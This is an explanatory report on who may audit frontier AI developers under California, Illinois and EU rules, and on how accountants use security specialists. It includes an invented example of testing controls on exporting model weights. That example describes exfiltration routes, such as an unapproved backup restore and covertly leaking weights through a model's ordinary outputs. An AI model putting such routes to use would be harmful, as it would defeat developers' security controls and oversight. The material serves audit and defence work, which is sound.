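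Earlier versions of the companion bill, SB 813, defined a covered audit more broadly. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as one that verifies whether the AI system or model itself complies with state law, or assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". Another version referred to minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The legislature then narrowed the definition to the controls around the system. This suits accountants, whose work includes testing controls. The effect on people who test models is less clear, because refusal training is arguably both a control and part of the model.

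To register, an auditor gives the agency:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, of no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

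An auditor with no certifications can leave that item blank. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to examine an applicant's skill before issuing a registration number, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not a state endorsement. Auditors must still display the number on their advertisements, and some customers will surely mistake it for a licence. The operating procedure may be the most useful item, because the agency publishes it and customers can compare auditors' methods. But auditors are allowed to redact trade secrets, which could remove most of what customers would want to compare.

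After registration, the auditor must make sure that the people on each audit collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. This rule is sensible because it applies to the team doing the work rather than to the firm's general reputation, which may rest on other people, and because it lets an accountant and a security researcher qualify together. But the auditor judges its own team, and the state is likely to check only if someone complains. The agency may adopt further standards of competence, so it could add a real test later.

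Registered auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards that suit the system, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There are plenty of standards for access controls but few for model safeguards, so this requirement helps least with the controls that are hardest to audit.

### Independence in California, and the accountants' exemption

AB 1405 goes further on independence than Illinois's ban on financial interests. An auditor may not take an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable fee doesn't count. It also may not evaluate a control that it designed, built or ran for the client, so a security firm that sold a developer a monitoring system could not audit that system.

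The law also restricts movement between auditors and developers. An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. During the audit, the people working on it may not seek or accept a job with the company. Earlier versions of the bill also barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit, but amendments removed this ban. They may now give the company a favourable report and negotiate for a job there as soon as the audit ends. But a long ban might have discouraged the people with the rarest skills from becoming auditors, since the companies they would audit are also their most likely employers.

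Licensed accountants must register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence standards if they comply with California's accountancy law and the AICPA's code of conduct and attestation standards. Those independence standards include the rule that a team must have the specialised expertise the audit demands. Accountants are instead bound only by their profession's own duty of competence, which they are the first to interpret. As written, AB 1405 therefore lets an accounting firm with no AI specialist satisfy the expertise rule by following accounting standards, while a firm of AI security researchers has to satisfy the rule itself.

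There is a case for the exemption because accountants already answer to a licensing board and peer reviewers, and a second set of independence rules for the same engagement would add cost and confusion. This argument is strong for conflicts of interest, which the profession has long regulated in detail, but much weaker for skill in AI security, which neither licensing nor peer review tests.

The rules on reports contain a similar exemption for accountants. Other registered auditors must give the client a signed report that covers the audit's scope and results, suitable remedies for any deficiency, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols. They must also describe the audit's limits, including anything within the scope that they did not assess and any material gap in the evidence or access they had. An accountant's report meets these requirements if it addresses the required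 subject matter and follows professional standards.

The description of gaps matters because AB 1405 gives the auditor no right to see anything. If a developer refuses to let the auditor test a classifier, the auditor has to record the refusal. But the report goes to the client, who doesn't have to publish it, unlike in Illinois. A customer should ask for the page on limitations before reading the conclusion.

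Every registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for ten years. An auditor using one set of work for both states could have trouble meeting this requirement, because a developer may forbid the auditor to copy or keep materials from an Illinois audit.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. If the offender is an accountant in good standing, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to judge an accountant's independence and documentation, but it would presumably need outside help to decide whether the accountant had missed an obvious weakness in a model's safeguards.

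AB 1405 gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom moved the deadline forward to 1 December 2027 through *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026) gives that date in one place and 1 May 2027 in another, but the May date is for the criteria under SB 813. The order does not mention the ban on unregistered auditors, which still starts in 2029. For about 13 months, customers will be able to find registered auditors while unregistered ones may continue to work.

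### California's independent verification organisations

SB 813 adds a second, voluntary tier. The Government Operations Agency designates AI auditors as Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs) if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing the methods for doing so. Companies, nonprofits and academic institutions can apply. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), comes closer than any other American law to having the state test whether an auditor knows AI.

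Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must develop criteria for judging applicants. It must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks, engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management.

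The law doesn't define "sufficient", so it seems to allow an agency official either to accept a list of doctorates or to make applicants find planted weaknesses in a test system. Much will depend on the working groups that the agency must consult, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know where the weaknesses are, but they also work for the companies that IVOs will assess, so criteria that are easy to meet would suit them. The law also encourages the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which may favour evidence of good procedure over evidence of technical skill.

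Under SB 813, the agency must consider lapses in an IVO's own cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend or terminate its designation, along with misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and doubts about competence. This provision is sound but weaker than the Pentagon's advance inspection of its defence assessors' systems, because the agency could first learn about an IVO's poor security from a breach.

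The law required the agency to publish application requirements, procedures and criteria by January 2028, and the executive order moved that deadline to 1 May 2027. The text sets no date for the first designation. Some press reports have made the law sound more immediate than it is. For example, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) states that the agency must certify IVOs by January 2028.

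No company has to hire an IVO, so the law encourages audits by offering a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Earlier versions gave developers much more protection. One made certification a defence to liability for personal injury or property damage, and a later one had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The Mondaq summary calls the enacted phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

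The phrase could also hurt a developer, because it makes the existence of an audit relevant whatever the auditor found. A plaintiff could reasonably cite a report describing a flaw the company never fixed. This weakens the incentive to hire an IVO, but also the incentive to choose a lenient one. The version that made certification a defence would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the quality of certificates would have depended on the state's willingness to remove bad certifiers.

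The agency must also, where practicable, accept work already done for a similar purpose. The Mondaq summary mentions SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 as possible sources, after a gap analysis. Repeating the test of a control such as the approval of code changes would waste time, but an old SOC 2 report is useful for assessing protection against theft of the weights only if it covered them.

### What California may require next

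The executive order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom asked whether developers should have to embed IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits, and whether an independent party should verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. He also asked whether IVOs should keep checking that a developer's "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down, still works.

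The recommendations appeared in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a repost of an Anadolu story, dates the report to 16 November. The governor announced it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The agency prepared the report with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

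The report proposes to make the voluntary tier compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and independent organisations would verify compliance while developers train, build and deploy their models. According to UA.News, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. That would fix two weaknesses of the Illinois act, under which an auditor may get only "materials" and the regulator gets a redacted report.

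The state could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. This would probably make audits more valuable than a longer list of prohibited relationships would, because a developer can shop for a lenient auditor in which it has no financial interest.

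None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Until they pass one, a developer in California can still decline every audit.

### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail on powerful general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to have independent external evaluators test its model for the most serious risks. The evaluators must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time.

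These criteria are more specific than anything in the American laws. An accounting firm's licence wouldn't be enough to meet them, but a small laboratory that had tested whether several models could help with cyberattacks would probably qualify. However, the criteria cover evaluating a model, not establishing whether a company's controls worked from January to June. The code separately lists independent external security reviews as one way to check a company's protections, but it describes the reviewers' qualifications in much less detail, so it is less clear which experts in protecting model weights would qualify.

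A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also means that a developer's judgement of who is "qualified" can determine whether any outsider looks at the model.

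Under Article 92 of the act, the Commission may itself evaluate a model when the information a company has supplied is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It may appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf, including members of the scientific panel that advises it. These experts must have particular expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.

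Here the Commission chooses the expert, and the developer can't refuse access merely because it dislikes the choice. The expert must be independent of every provider, not just the company under audit, which rules out many of the people who know most about how these companies protect their models. The Commission calls on these experts when it has a reason to investigate, so they don't replace an annual auditor.

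### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that the companies are to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court, so a signatory that hired an unqualified auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

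A promise to appoint an auditor is also unlikely to spare these companies an audit in Illinois. The state can let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of SB 315, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, that standard must also require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

### Registration, declared competence and proven skill

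Suppose two firms want to audit how a frontier developer protects its model weights and safeguards. One is an accounting firm that hired an AI safety researcher as a contractor for an earlier job. The other is a team of four testers who regularly get past the safeguards of leading models but have never planned an audit or written an assurance report.

The accountants and the testers could both register under AB 1405. The accountants could rely on their professional standards, but the testers would have to assemble a team that also had audit skills, and could get into trouble if they didn't. In Illinois, the accountants could cite the researcher as evidence of their competence, and the testers could cite their own expertise, but the testers would have trouble showing that they follow generally accepted auditing standards. Under the European code, the testers would be the natural choice to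 evaluate the model, and the accountants would have little to offer.

None of these rules would require either firm to break into a system while an official watched. AB 1405 requires an auditor to file its details, then leaves it to judge whether it meets the standard of competence. SB 315 requires an auditor to demonstrate competence, but first to the developer that wants to hire it. The European code gives weight to experience, which is better evidence than a declaration, though a person can work for years and find very few flaws.

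California's criteria for IVOs could be different. SB 813 requires "demonstrated expertise", which a public agency judges before designating an IVO. The agency could set a practical exam like those penetration testers already take, with a model's safeguards as the target, or it could accept a well-written application. It has until 1 May 2027 to decide.

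## How do the licensed examiner and the specialist divide the work?

Accountants who have never attacked a model and testers who have never written an assurance report can fill each other's gaps. Accountants already work with outsiders when an opinion depends on the value of a pension liability or the amount of oil in a field. The examiner brings in a specialist (international standards say "expert"), a person or firm with expertise outside auditing, and uses the specialist's work as evidence. Only the examiner signs the report, and he is responsible for the whole conclusion, including any part that rests on work he could not have done himself.

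In the United States, two sections of the AICPA's attestation standards govern this arrangement. AT-C section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, and AT-C section 205 adds rules for examining a claim that the company makes, as in a SOC 2 report. An accountant applies both together, in what Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* calls a "building blocks approach". Internationally, examiners follow nearly the same steps under ISAE 3000 (Revised).

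### From accepting the work to signing the report

Before accepting an engagement, the partner in charge must be satisfied that the team and any specialists together have the skills it requires. The need for a specialist may also emerge later. Unified Compliance's *Engage subject matter experts when the auditor requires additional expertise*, a collection of extracts from auditing rules, includes a passage from the AICPA's 2022 guide to SOC 2 that says an accountant "may" seek help from an IT specialist who knows, for example, an unusual or proprietary operating system. Whether a specialist is brought in therefore depends largely on whether the accountant notices what he doesn't know. Someone who has only examined ordinary business software could treat a cluster of AI chips as ordinary servers and plan the usual tests.

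The examiner then evaluates the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity. A specialist may know the subject well but have too little time, or have both but also have a stake in the result. If the specialist comes from outside the examiner's firm, the examiner must also consider interests and relationships that could bias the specialist.

The examiner also has to learn something about the specialist's field. AT-C 205 requires "a sufficient understanding of the field of expertise", which means enough to decide what the specialist should do and to judge the resulting work. When the audit covers whether model weights can leave a data centre, the examiner should know that backups and debugging tools may offer routes that the approval system doesn't cover, but doesn't need to be able to use those routes.

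The examiner and the specialist agree on the nature, scope and objectives of the specialist's work, who will do what, how they will communicate, and what the specialist must keep confidential. If the agreed scope is as vague as "review the security of the weights", the specialist may spend a week on the firewall and never open the backup system, and the examiner will have little ground for complaint.

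When the specialist delivers her findings, the examiner evaluates whether they are adequate for his purpose. He considers whether they are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether her assumptions and methods make sense, and whether her data were complete and accurate. Accountants are especially good at checking the data. If the company gave her a list of 40 accounts with access to the weights, but the login system shows 43, her conclusions don't cover every account. He can then ask her for more work or get the missing evidence another way.

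The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) writes both ISAE 3000 and the standard for specialists in audits of financial statements, and says that the steps in ISAE 3000 are consistent with the other standard's core requirements. This makes the procedure familiar, but it also means that the procedure developed around fields such as valuation, where specialists have settled methods and an examiner can compare one specialist's answer with another's.

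Once the examiner has followed these steps and found the specialist's work adequate, he may accept her findings in her own field as evidence. He remains fully responsible for the report, even if it is wrong because she missed something, since the bank relied on an opinion that only he signed.

Under ISAE 3000, the examiner's report may refer to the specialist as long as the wording doesn't suggest that the examiner is any less responsible. Under AT-C 205, a report with an unmodified opinion may not refer to the specialist's work. If the opinion is modified, the examiner may mention an outside specialist to help readers understand the modification, but must make clear that the examiner remains responsible for the opinion.

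The American rule is sensible because readers could mistake a famous security researcher's name for a second opinion. But customers would like to know whether anyone who understood AI security took part in the audit, and a bank can't tell that from a clean opinion on an AI company's controls. Illinois's new law requires an audit report to list the people who worked on the audit, so an accountant who reports there under AICPA standards will have to satisfy both rules, presumably by putting the list outside the opinion.

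### Who counts as a specialist?

A security tester can have different roles in an engagement, and the rules depend on the role. The table follows international usage except where it mentions the United States.

| Position | What puts someone there | How the examiner treats them |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the engagement team | Performs audit procedures, whoever the employer is | Directs and reviews the work; the ethics code's independence rules apply |
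| Specialist inside the firm | Is a partner or employee of the examiner's firm or network, including temporary staff | Evaluates skill and objectivity, with the firm's own quality controls to lean on |
| External specialist | Comes from outside and works in a field other than auditing | Evaluates the specialist, then tests whether the work is adequate |
| Subcontractor under direction | Comes from outside, but works under the examiner's direction, supervision and review | Treats the work much like that of his own team |
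| The client's own expert | Helps the company prepare its claim | Treats the work as information from management |
| Second examiner | Performs part of the assurance work as an accountant | Checks competence and independence; in the US, may name the second examiner and divide responsibility |

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that accountants in many countries follow. Its staff publication *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) distinguishes external specialists from members of the engagement and audit teams. If a firm engages an outsider to perform IT-related audit procedures, he is a member of the engagement team, even if he has never worked for an accounting firm. Someone the firm consults under its quality rules also belongs to the audit team if she can directly influence the outcome. An external specialist instead works in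 her own field and gives the examiner a result, on which he performs his own procedures.

The line between audit work and specialist work is hard to draw in security. Checking whether each export of the model weights had two approvals is an audit procedure, while looking for an export route that nobody has thought of is closer to work in the tester's own field. One person could do both. The label matters because members of the examiner's team must meet the independence rules themselves, whereas an external specialist only has to satisfy the examiner that she is objective enough. A firm that wants to use a tester who still holds shares in the developer would therefore have a motive to classify all her work as specialist work.

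Accounting firms may also form joint ventures with AI security companies. The staff guide discusses a similar venture with experts on greenhouse gas emissions. If the accounting firm controls the venture, or both belong to the same network, the venture's people are internal experts and the independence rules apply to them. Otherwise, they can be external specialists, as long as they don't perform assurance procedures or give consultations that directly influence the result.

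A specialist may hire another specialist because she lacks a particular skill or is short of time. The examiner then has to evaluate both, because IESBA counts the second specialist among the first's resources. Examiners have reason to check for this in security testing, where the well-known specialist named in the proposal may not be the person who runs the tests.

If a developer pays a security firm to attack its network and then cites the firm's report in support of its claim, the examiner treats the report as evidence from the company, even if it is excellent. The company's management takes responsibility for it. Reading the report is not enough to make the security firm the examiner's own specialist.

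A second examiner might be an Irish accounting firm that examines a developer's data centre in Dublin. AT-C 105 covers this under "Using the Work of Another Practitioner", which O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* lists separately from the assignment of specialists. The lead examiner can take responsibility for the Irish firm's work or refer to the firm in his report, but he can't divide responsibility with a specialist this way. The difference makes sense because the Irish firm is accountable under its own licence and professional standards.

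Other categories are possible. For audits of American listed companies, the SEC, the US securities regulator, has described rules that apply a supervisory approach to both employed and outside specialists. How much the auditor checks depends on the risk and on how much the specialist's work matters to the claim. Those rules don't govern SOC 2 reports, but their emphasis on risk would suit security, where an outsider's unsupervised work may support the whole conclusion.

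### Internal auditors

A developer can also check its own controls through an internal audit function, which normally reports to the board rather than to the managers who run the controls. It can staff this function in three ways:

- In-house: the company's own employees do the audits. They know the systems and can return to them all year, but a small team may contain nobody who knows how to attack a model.
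- Co-sourced: employees run the function and bring in outsiders for audits that need special skills.
- Outsourced: an outside firm does the audits, while someone at the company remains responsible for the function.

Co-sourcing looks like the best fit for most frontier developers, since employees can follow up on findings after the outside testers have left. The employees and testers divide the work much as an examiner and a specialist do. But even an outsourced function works for the company, so its reports don't give a customer independent assurance.

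An outside examiner can still use internal auditors' work. AT-C 205 has separate rules for this, which O'Reilly's *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements* lists next to the rules on specialists. The examiner has to judge the auditors' competence, their objectivity, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way. Internal auditors who have tested export approvals every month can save him a lot of sampling. He should be more careful about hiring the specialist who helped them. If she advised the company on the export controls in March and works for the examiner in July, she may end up assessing her own advice.

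### What the AICPA proposes to change

In February 2026, the AICPA's standards board proposed a revision of AT-C 105 and 205. The revised 205 would add requirements on using the work of management's specialist and on using information that another individual has reported on, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. Both additions would be useful for AI companies, which often support their claims with outside test reports. When the subject is whether controls operated effectively, the examiner would also assess risk based on the controls' underlying objective. For export controls, the examiner would start from what the controls are supposed to prevent, which is better than starting from a list of the company's existing controls.

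The proposals distinguish the resources of an engagement from the sources of information that an examiner uses as evidence. The examiner's own specialist would presumably be a resource, and the client's specialist a source. RSM, an accounting firm, strongly supported the distinction in its answers to AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026). But it objected to the term "management's specialist" because management isn't always responsible for the subject matter, and suggested "responsible party's specialist" instead. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, also supported the distinction and accepted the definition as drafted (GAO, 2026).

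Under the draft, neither managers responsible for the subject matter nor contractors who do management's job count as specialists. So a developer couldn't present its head of security as a specialist on the controls he runs, even if he knows them better than anyone else.

RSM also said that, in its experience, engagement partners working under the current AT-C 105 often record the basis for their determinations with a yes/no sign-off, supported by a review of the file and discussions with the team. It asked whether the revised standard would require a written explanation. A later reviewer would learn very little from a yes/no sign-off about why a partner determined that a team could judge an attack on an AI system.

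Comments closed on 30 June 2026. If the board finalizes the standards, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Proposes Revised Definition of 'Attest Engagement Team' in Ethics Code* reports that the AICPA's ethics committee has separately proposed a new definition of "attest engagement team", so the American distinction between team members and specialists may also change.

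### The international test of an external specialist

The most detailed rules on choosing a specialist appear in IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025). The code lists the assessment of IT systems, "including those related to cybersecurity", among the kinds of work an external expert may do. It doesn't list AI, but it says the work can be in an emerging field.

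Competence means the nature and level of the specialist's expertise. The factors that the examiner considers include:

- whether her credentials, education, training, experience and reputation match the work
- whether she belongs to a professional body or answers to a regulator, is in good standing there, and has a disciplinary record
- whether professional standards, legal requirements or generally accepted practices govern her work
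- whether she can explain her inputs, assumptions and methods
- whether she has done similar work before

A specialist's capabilities are her ability to use her competence in the circumstances, which depends on her resources and time. Even an excellent tester lacks the capabilities she needs if she has only two days and no access to the backup system.

Objectivity concerns the effect of bias, conflicts of interest and undue influence on the specialist's judgement. The examiner considers whether the specialist has a conflict of interest, whether he knows of any bias on her part, whether her fee depends on the result, and whether she will rely on her own or her employer's earlier work. The code's examples of such work include advising the client on the same matter and designing, operating or monitoring the IT system under examination. Earlier work matters a great deal in security, because the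 tester who knows a developer's defences best may have designed some of them.

For an assurance engagement, the examiner must ask the specialist for written information about financial interests in the company, conflicts of interest, and previous or current engagements there. The request covers the specialist, her employer, and every member of her team who works directly on the job. For financial interests and conflicts of interest, it also covers her immediate family. She has to agree to report any changes until the examiner issues his report. He doesn't have to verify her answers, but he should investigate if he doubts them.

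The code has a much longer list of questions for audits and reviews of the financial statements of listed companies and other public interest entities, including questions about loans, gifts, and public statements in favour of the client. This list doesn't apply to other assurance engagements, so a specialist who works on an AI company's security report gets the shorter one even if the company is publicly listed. The examiner must still consider asking for more information. Asking about public statements would be sensible, since AI researchers often take sides for or against particular developers.

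The examiner may not use the specialist's work if he can't determine whether she is competent, capable and objective, if he determines that she lacks the competence or capabilities, or if threats to her objectivity remain too great after he has tried to reduce them. Safeguards such as giving part of the work to someone else can deal with a conflict of interest, but they can't make an incompetent specialist's work usable.

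A refusal to disclose triggers the ban, whatever the reason. IESBA gives legal confidentiality and business reasons as examples. AI testers commonly work under confidential contracts, but the examiner is asking about a tester's work for the examiner's client, and that client can usually release her from its contract. Secrecy laws could prevent a tester from a government laboratory from answering.

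IESBA acknowledges that an emerging field might lack some of the evidence of an expert's competence, such as a professional body, standards or public recognition. The examiner may then consider the expert's experience in a similar or established field that provides a reasonable basis for the work. This guidance helps mainly with the parts of AI security that resemble older security work. Someone who has spent years protecting cryptographic keys could reasonably qualify to test whether one employee can copy a file of weights, but relying on that experience to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests would be hard to justify.

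The code's test applies to assurance reports that cover a period beginning on or after 15 December 2026, or the state of affairs on a given date from that day onward. The IAASB has added a matching ban to ISAE 3000, and that ban applies to engagements that begin on or after the same day. So an examiner who begins work in January 2027 on controls from July to December 2026 is subject to the ban in ISAE 3000, but not yet to the code's new test.

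The ban in ISAE 3000 is also less demanding. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators wanted the IAASB's standard on financial audits to require written information from external experts. The board declined because not every ethics code requires it. But it agreed to state explicitly that an examiner can't use the work of an expert who lacks the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity, which its standards had only implied.

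These international rules don't bind accountants who report only under AICPA standards and follow the AICPA's own code. AT-C 205 requires these accountants to evaluate the same three qualities. They may find the IESBA's factors useful, but a peer reviewer couldn't fault them for not applying those factors.

### An invented example: exporting the weights

Suppose a developer claims that from 1 January to 30 June 2027, no single employee could export the weights of its best model. An accountant examines the claim for a bank under ISAE 3000, with the new IESBA test applying, and engages a security specialist from another firm. She chooses her own methods and he tests her results afterwards, so he treats her as an external specialist. If he told her which accounts to try and reviewed each attempt, she would belong to his team.

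The specialist's written answers show that her employer advised the developer on its login system in 2026. The examiner therefore gives the login system to a different specialist and keeps her on the rest. They divide the work as follows.

| Task | Examiner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Define the claim | Decides whether "employee" and "export" have meanings that the bank can use | Points out gaps, such as contractors and partial copies |
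| Find the routes out | Checks her list of routes against the company's inventory of systems | Works out how weights could leave each system |
| Establish who has access | Compares accounts with staff and contractor records | Identifies shared and automated accounts |
| Test past exports | Draws 25 of the 140 recorded exports and checks each for two approvals | Explains what the log entries mean |
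| Try to beat the controls | Gets the company's permission, agrees limits and watches | Tries to export a dummy file without a second person |
| Weigh a flaw | Decides whether it is material to the claim | Explains how an employee could exploit it |
| Conclude | Forms the conclusion and signs | No role |

All 25 exports had two approvals, but in April the specialist finds that an engineer on night duty can restore a backup of the weights to a storage account outside the protected network. The backup software is older than the approval rule and doesn't require a second approval. The specialist restores a dummy file this way while the examiner watches. The examiner then checks the access list and finds six engineers who could have restored the real weights the same way.

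He then finds out how long the route has existed, whether anyone has used it, and whether another control blocks it. The logs contain no such restore since January. That is reassuring for the bank, but the claim still fails because it says that no single employee *could* export the weights. The company also has an alarm that sounds when a large file leaves the network, which might lead to an arrest but wouldn't prevent the copy.

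The company closes the route on 3 May, but the claim is still false for the first four months. The examiner could issue a conclusion with an exception for the backup system if he considered the problem contained. But "nobody could export the weights alone, except six engineers" is close to the opposite of the original claim, so an adverse conclusion seems more honest. The company might instead withdraw the claim and make one about the period from 3 May. The examiner would then have to consider whether the shorter period would mislead the bank. The specialist can tell him how serious she thinks the flaw is, but he decides which conclusion to issue.

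The specialist next reports that an engineer who can install debugging software on the machines that serve the model could read the weights from the chips' memory and hide them piece by piece in the model's ordinary answers. The developer's head of security replies that extracting the weights this way would take decades. The examiner doesn't understand the method well enough to know who is right.

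The examiner can't omit the specialist's finding just because it is inconvenient or he doesn't understand it, and he can't simply accept the company's answer. He can ask the specialist to break her argument into steps until he reaches something he can check. In this case, the disagreement is about how fast the route can carry data. If the weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and the route carries a million bytes a second, the theft takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a thousand bytes a second, it takes 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The examiner can follow that calculation without understanding chip memory. He can then ask the specialist to measure the speed with random data and have a second specialist repeat the measurement.

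If the measurement supports her, the examiner has found another flaw. If nobody can measure the speed, or the specialists disagree and he can't establish why, he lacks evidence on a point that could prove the claim false. He then has to qualify his conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement if the law allows, because an unmodified conclusion would be a guess in the company's favour.

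### Judging work that the examiner could not do

The speed calculation helped the examiner because the specialist had found a possible way to get the weights out through the chips' memory. If she had reported that she saw no way to do this, the company would not have objected, and he might never have asked her to explain. A clean finding that he doesn't understand is more dangerous to him than an alarming one, because nobody in the engagement has a reason to challenge it.

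IESBA recognises part of this difficulty. Even when a specialist passes its test, IESBA says the accountant's own integrity and competence are under threat if he can't "understand and explain" her conclusions. It also warns that he may defer to her because of her perceived authority, or feel pressure from his firm to accept work that has already taken a lot of time and money. This pressure can start early, because a specialist may begin work before the examiner has finished evaluating her. If he then can't establish her competence, he has to discard work that his client may be expecting within days.

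There is still a reasonable case for the arrangement, because judging a security test is easier than running one, and a careful outsider can spot many of the mistakes. An examiner can see that the specialist tested a copy of the system with different settings, that her list of routes omits a data centre, or that she sounds more confident in her summary than in her notes. He can also ask what she would expect to see if she were wrong. These checks require persistence and some knowledge of the field, and they are a routine part of an auditor's job.

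The case is weaker for the accountant judging what the specialist didn't try, because he needs to know what a better specialist would have tried. IESBA's general standard for his judgement requires him to ask whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably reach the same conclusions. IESBA explains that this imaginary person has the knowledge to understand and evaluate those conclusions, so the accountant has to predict the opinion of someone who knows more than he does.

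IESBA suggests several actions that might help, including having another expert repeat the work. This is a good way to confirm a reported flaw, because a second tester can follow the same steps and see whether the file leaves the network. It is less reliable for confirming that there are no flaws, because two testers who learned the same methods may overlook the same route. Their agreement would then make the examiner more confident without making him better informed. Under the code, work is less risky to rely on if two parties would be unlikely to produce materially different results. That is often true of a configuration check, but much less so of an open-ended attack.

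If the two specialists disagree, the examiner has to decide between them, even though he hired the first one to help him with that kind of judgement. He can ask both to demonstrate what they claim, as in the example. If a demonstration can't settle the dispute, a third specialist may break the tie, but a majority vote is a poor substitute for an examiner who understands the question. Repeating the work may also double its cost, and specialists are already hard to find.

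Outside consultation is cheaper. A qualified person not involved in the test can read the specialist's plan before the test starts and tell the examiner what is missing. This is probably the best use of a second expert's time, because a gap in the plan is easier to spot than a mistake in the result and can still be fixed. But the consultant has to see confidential details of the developer's defences, which the developer may refuse to share. Depending on how the firm arranges the consultation, the independence rules for team members may also apply to the consultant.

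IESBA also mentions agreeing with the client on more time or resources. This helps an examiner who is slow to understand a finding because he is busy, but not one who lacks the background to understand it.

All of these are suggestions. Even for a highly complex subject, IESBA doesn't require the examiner to engage a second specialist to evaluate the first. He must obtain written disclosures of the specialist's interests, but the code only "encourages" him to document how he evaluated her. IAASB declined to add a specific documentation requirement and left the extent to professional judgement. The file may therefore record the specialist's shareholdings in full but include very little about why the examiner thought she could break into an AI system.

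An examiner could test the specialist's ability directly, although this isn't among IESBA's suggested safeguards. With the developer's permission, he could have someone else plant several export routes in a copy of the system and see how many she finds. If she misses most of them, he has found a weakness that her credentials didn't show. Even if she finds them all, he knows only that she can find the kinds of flaws the other person knew how to plant.

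## What must a team know to audit the security of a frontier model?

An examiner needs to know how someone might steal or damage a frontier model before choosing specialists or planting flaws to test them. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the American research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as stealing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an engineer, picking up signals that leak from a computer's electronics, and staging an armed break-in.

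RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff, senior people at AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts helped RAND estimate how feasible each attack route was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) by the class of attacker each should withstand. It generally assigned a protection to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible.

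| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Testing that RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Reviews by outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An elite outside team that sees the design and code and also plays the insider |
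| SL4 | The standard operations of leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies, and repeated attempts to take the weights out |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A search for flaws that even the software's makers don't know about |

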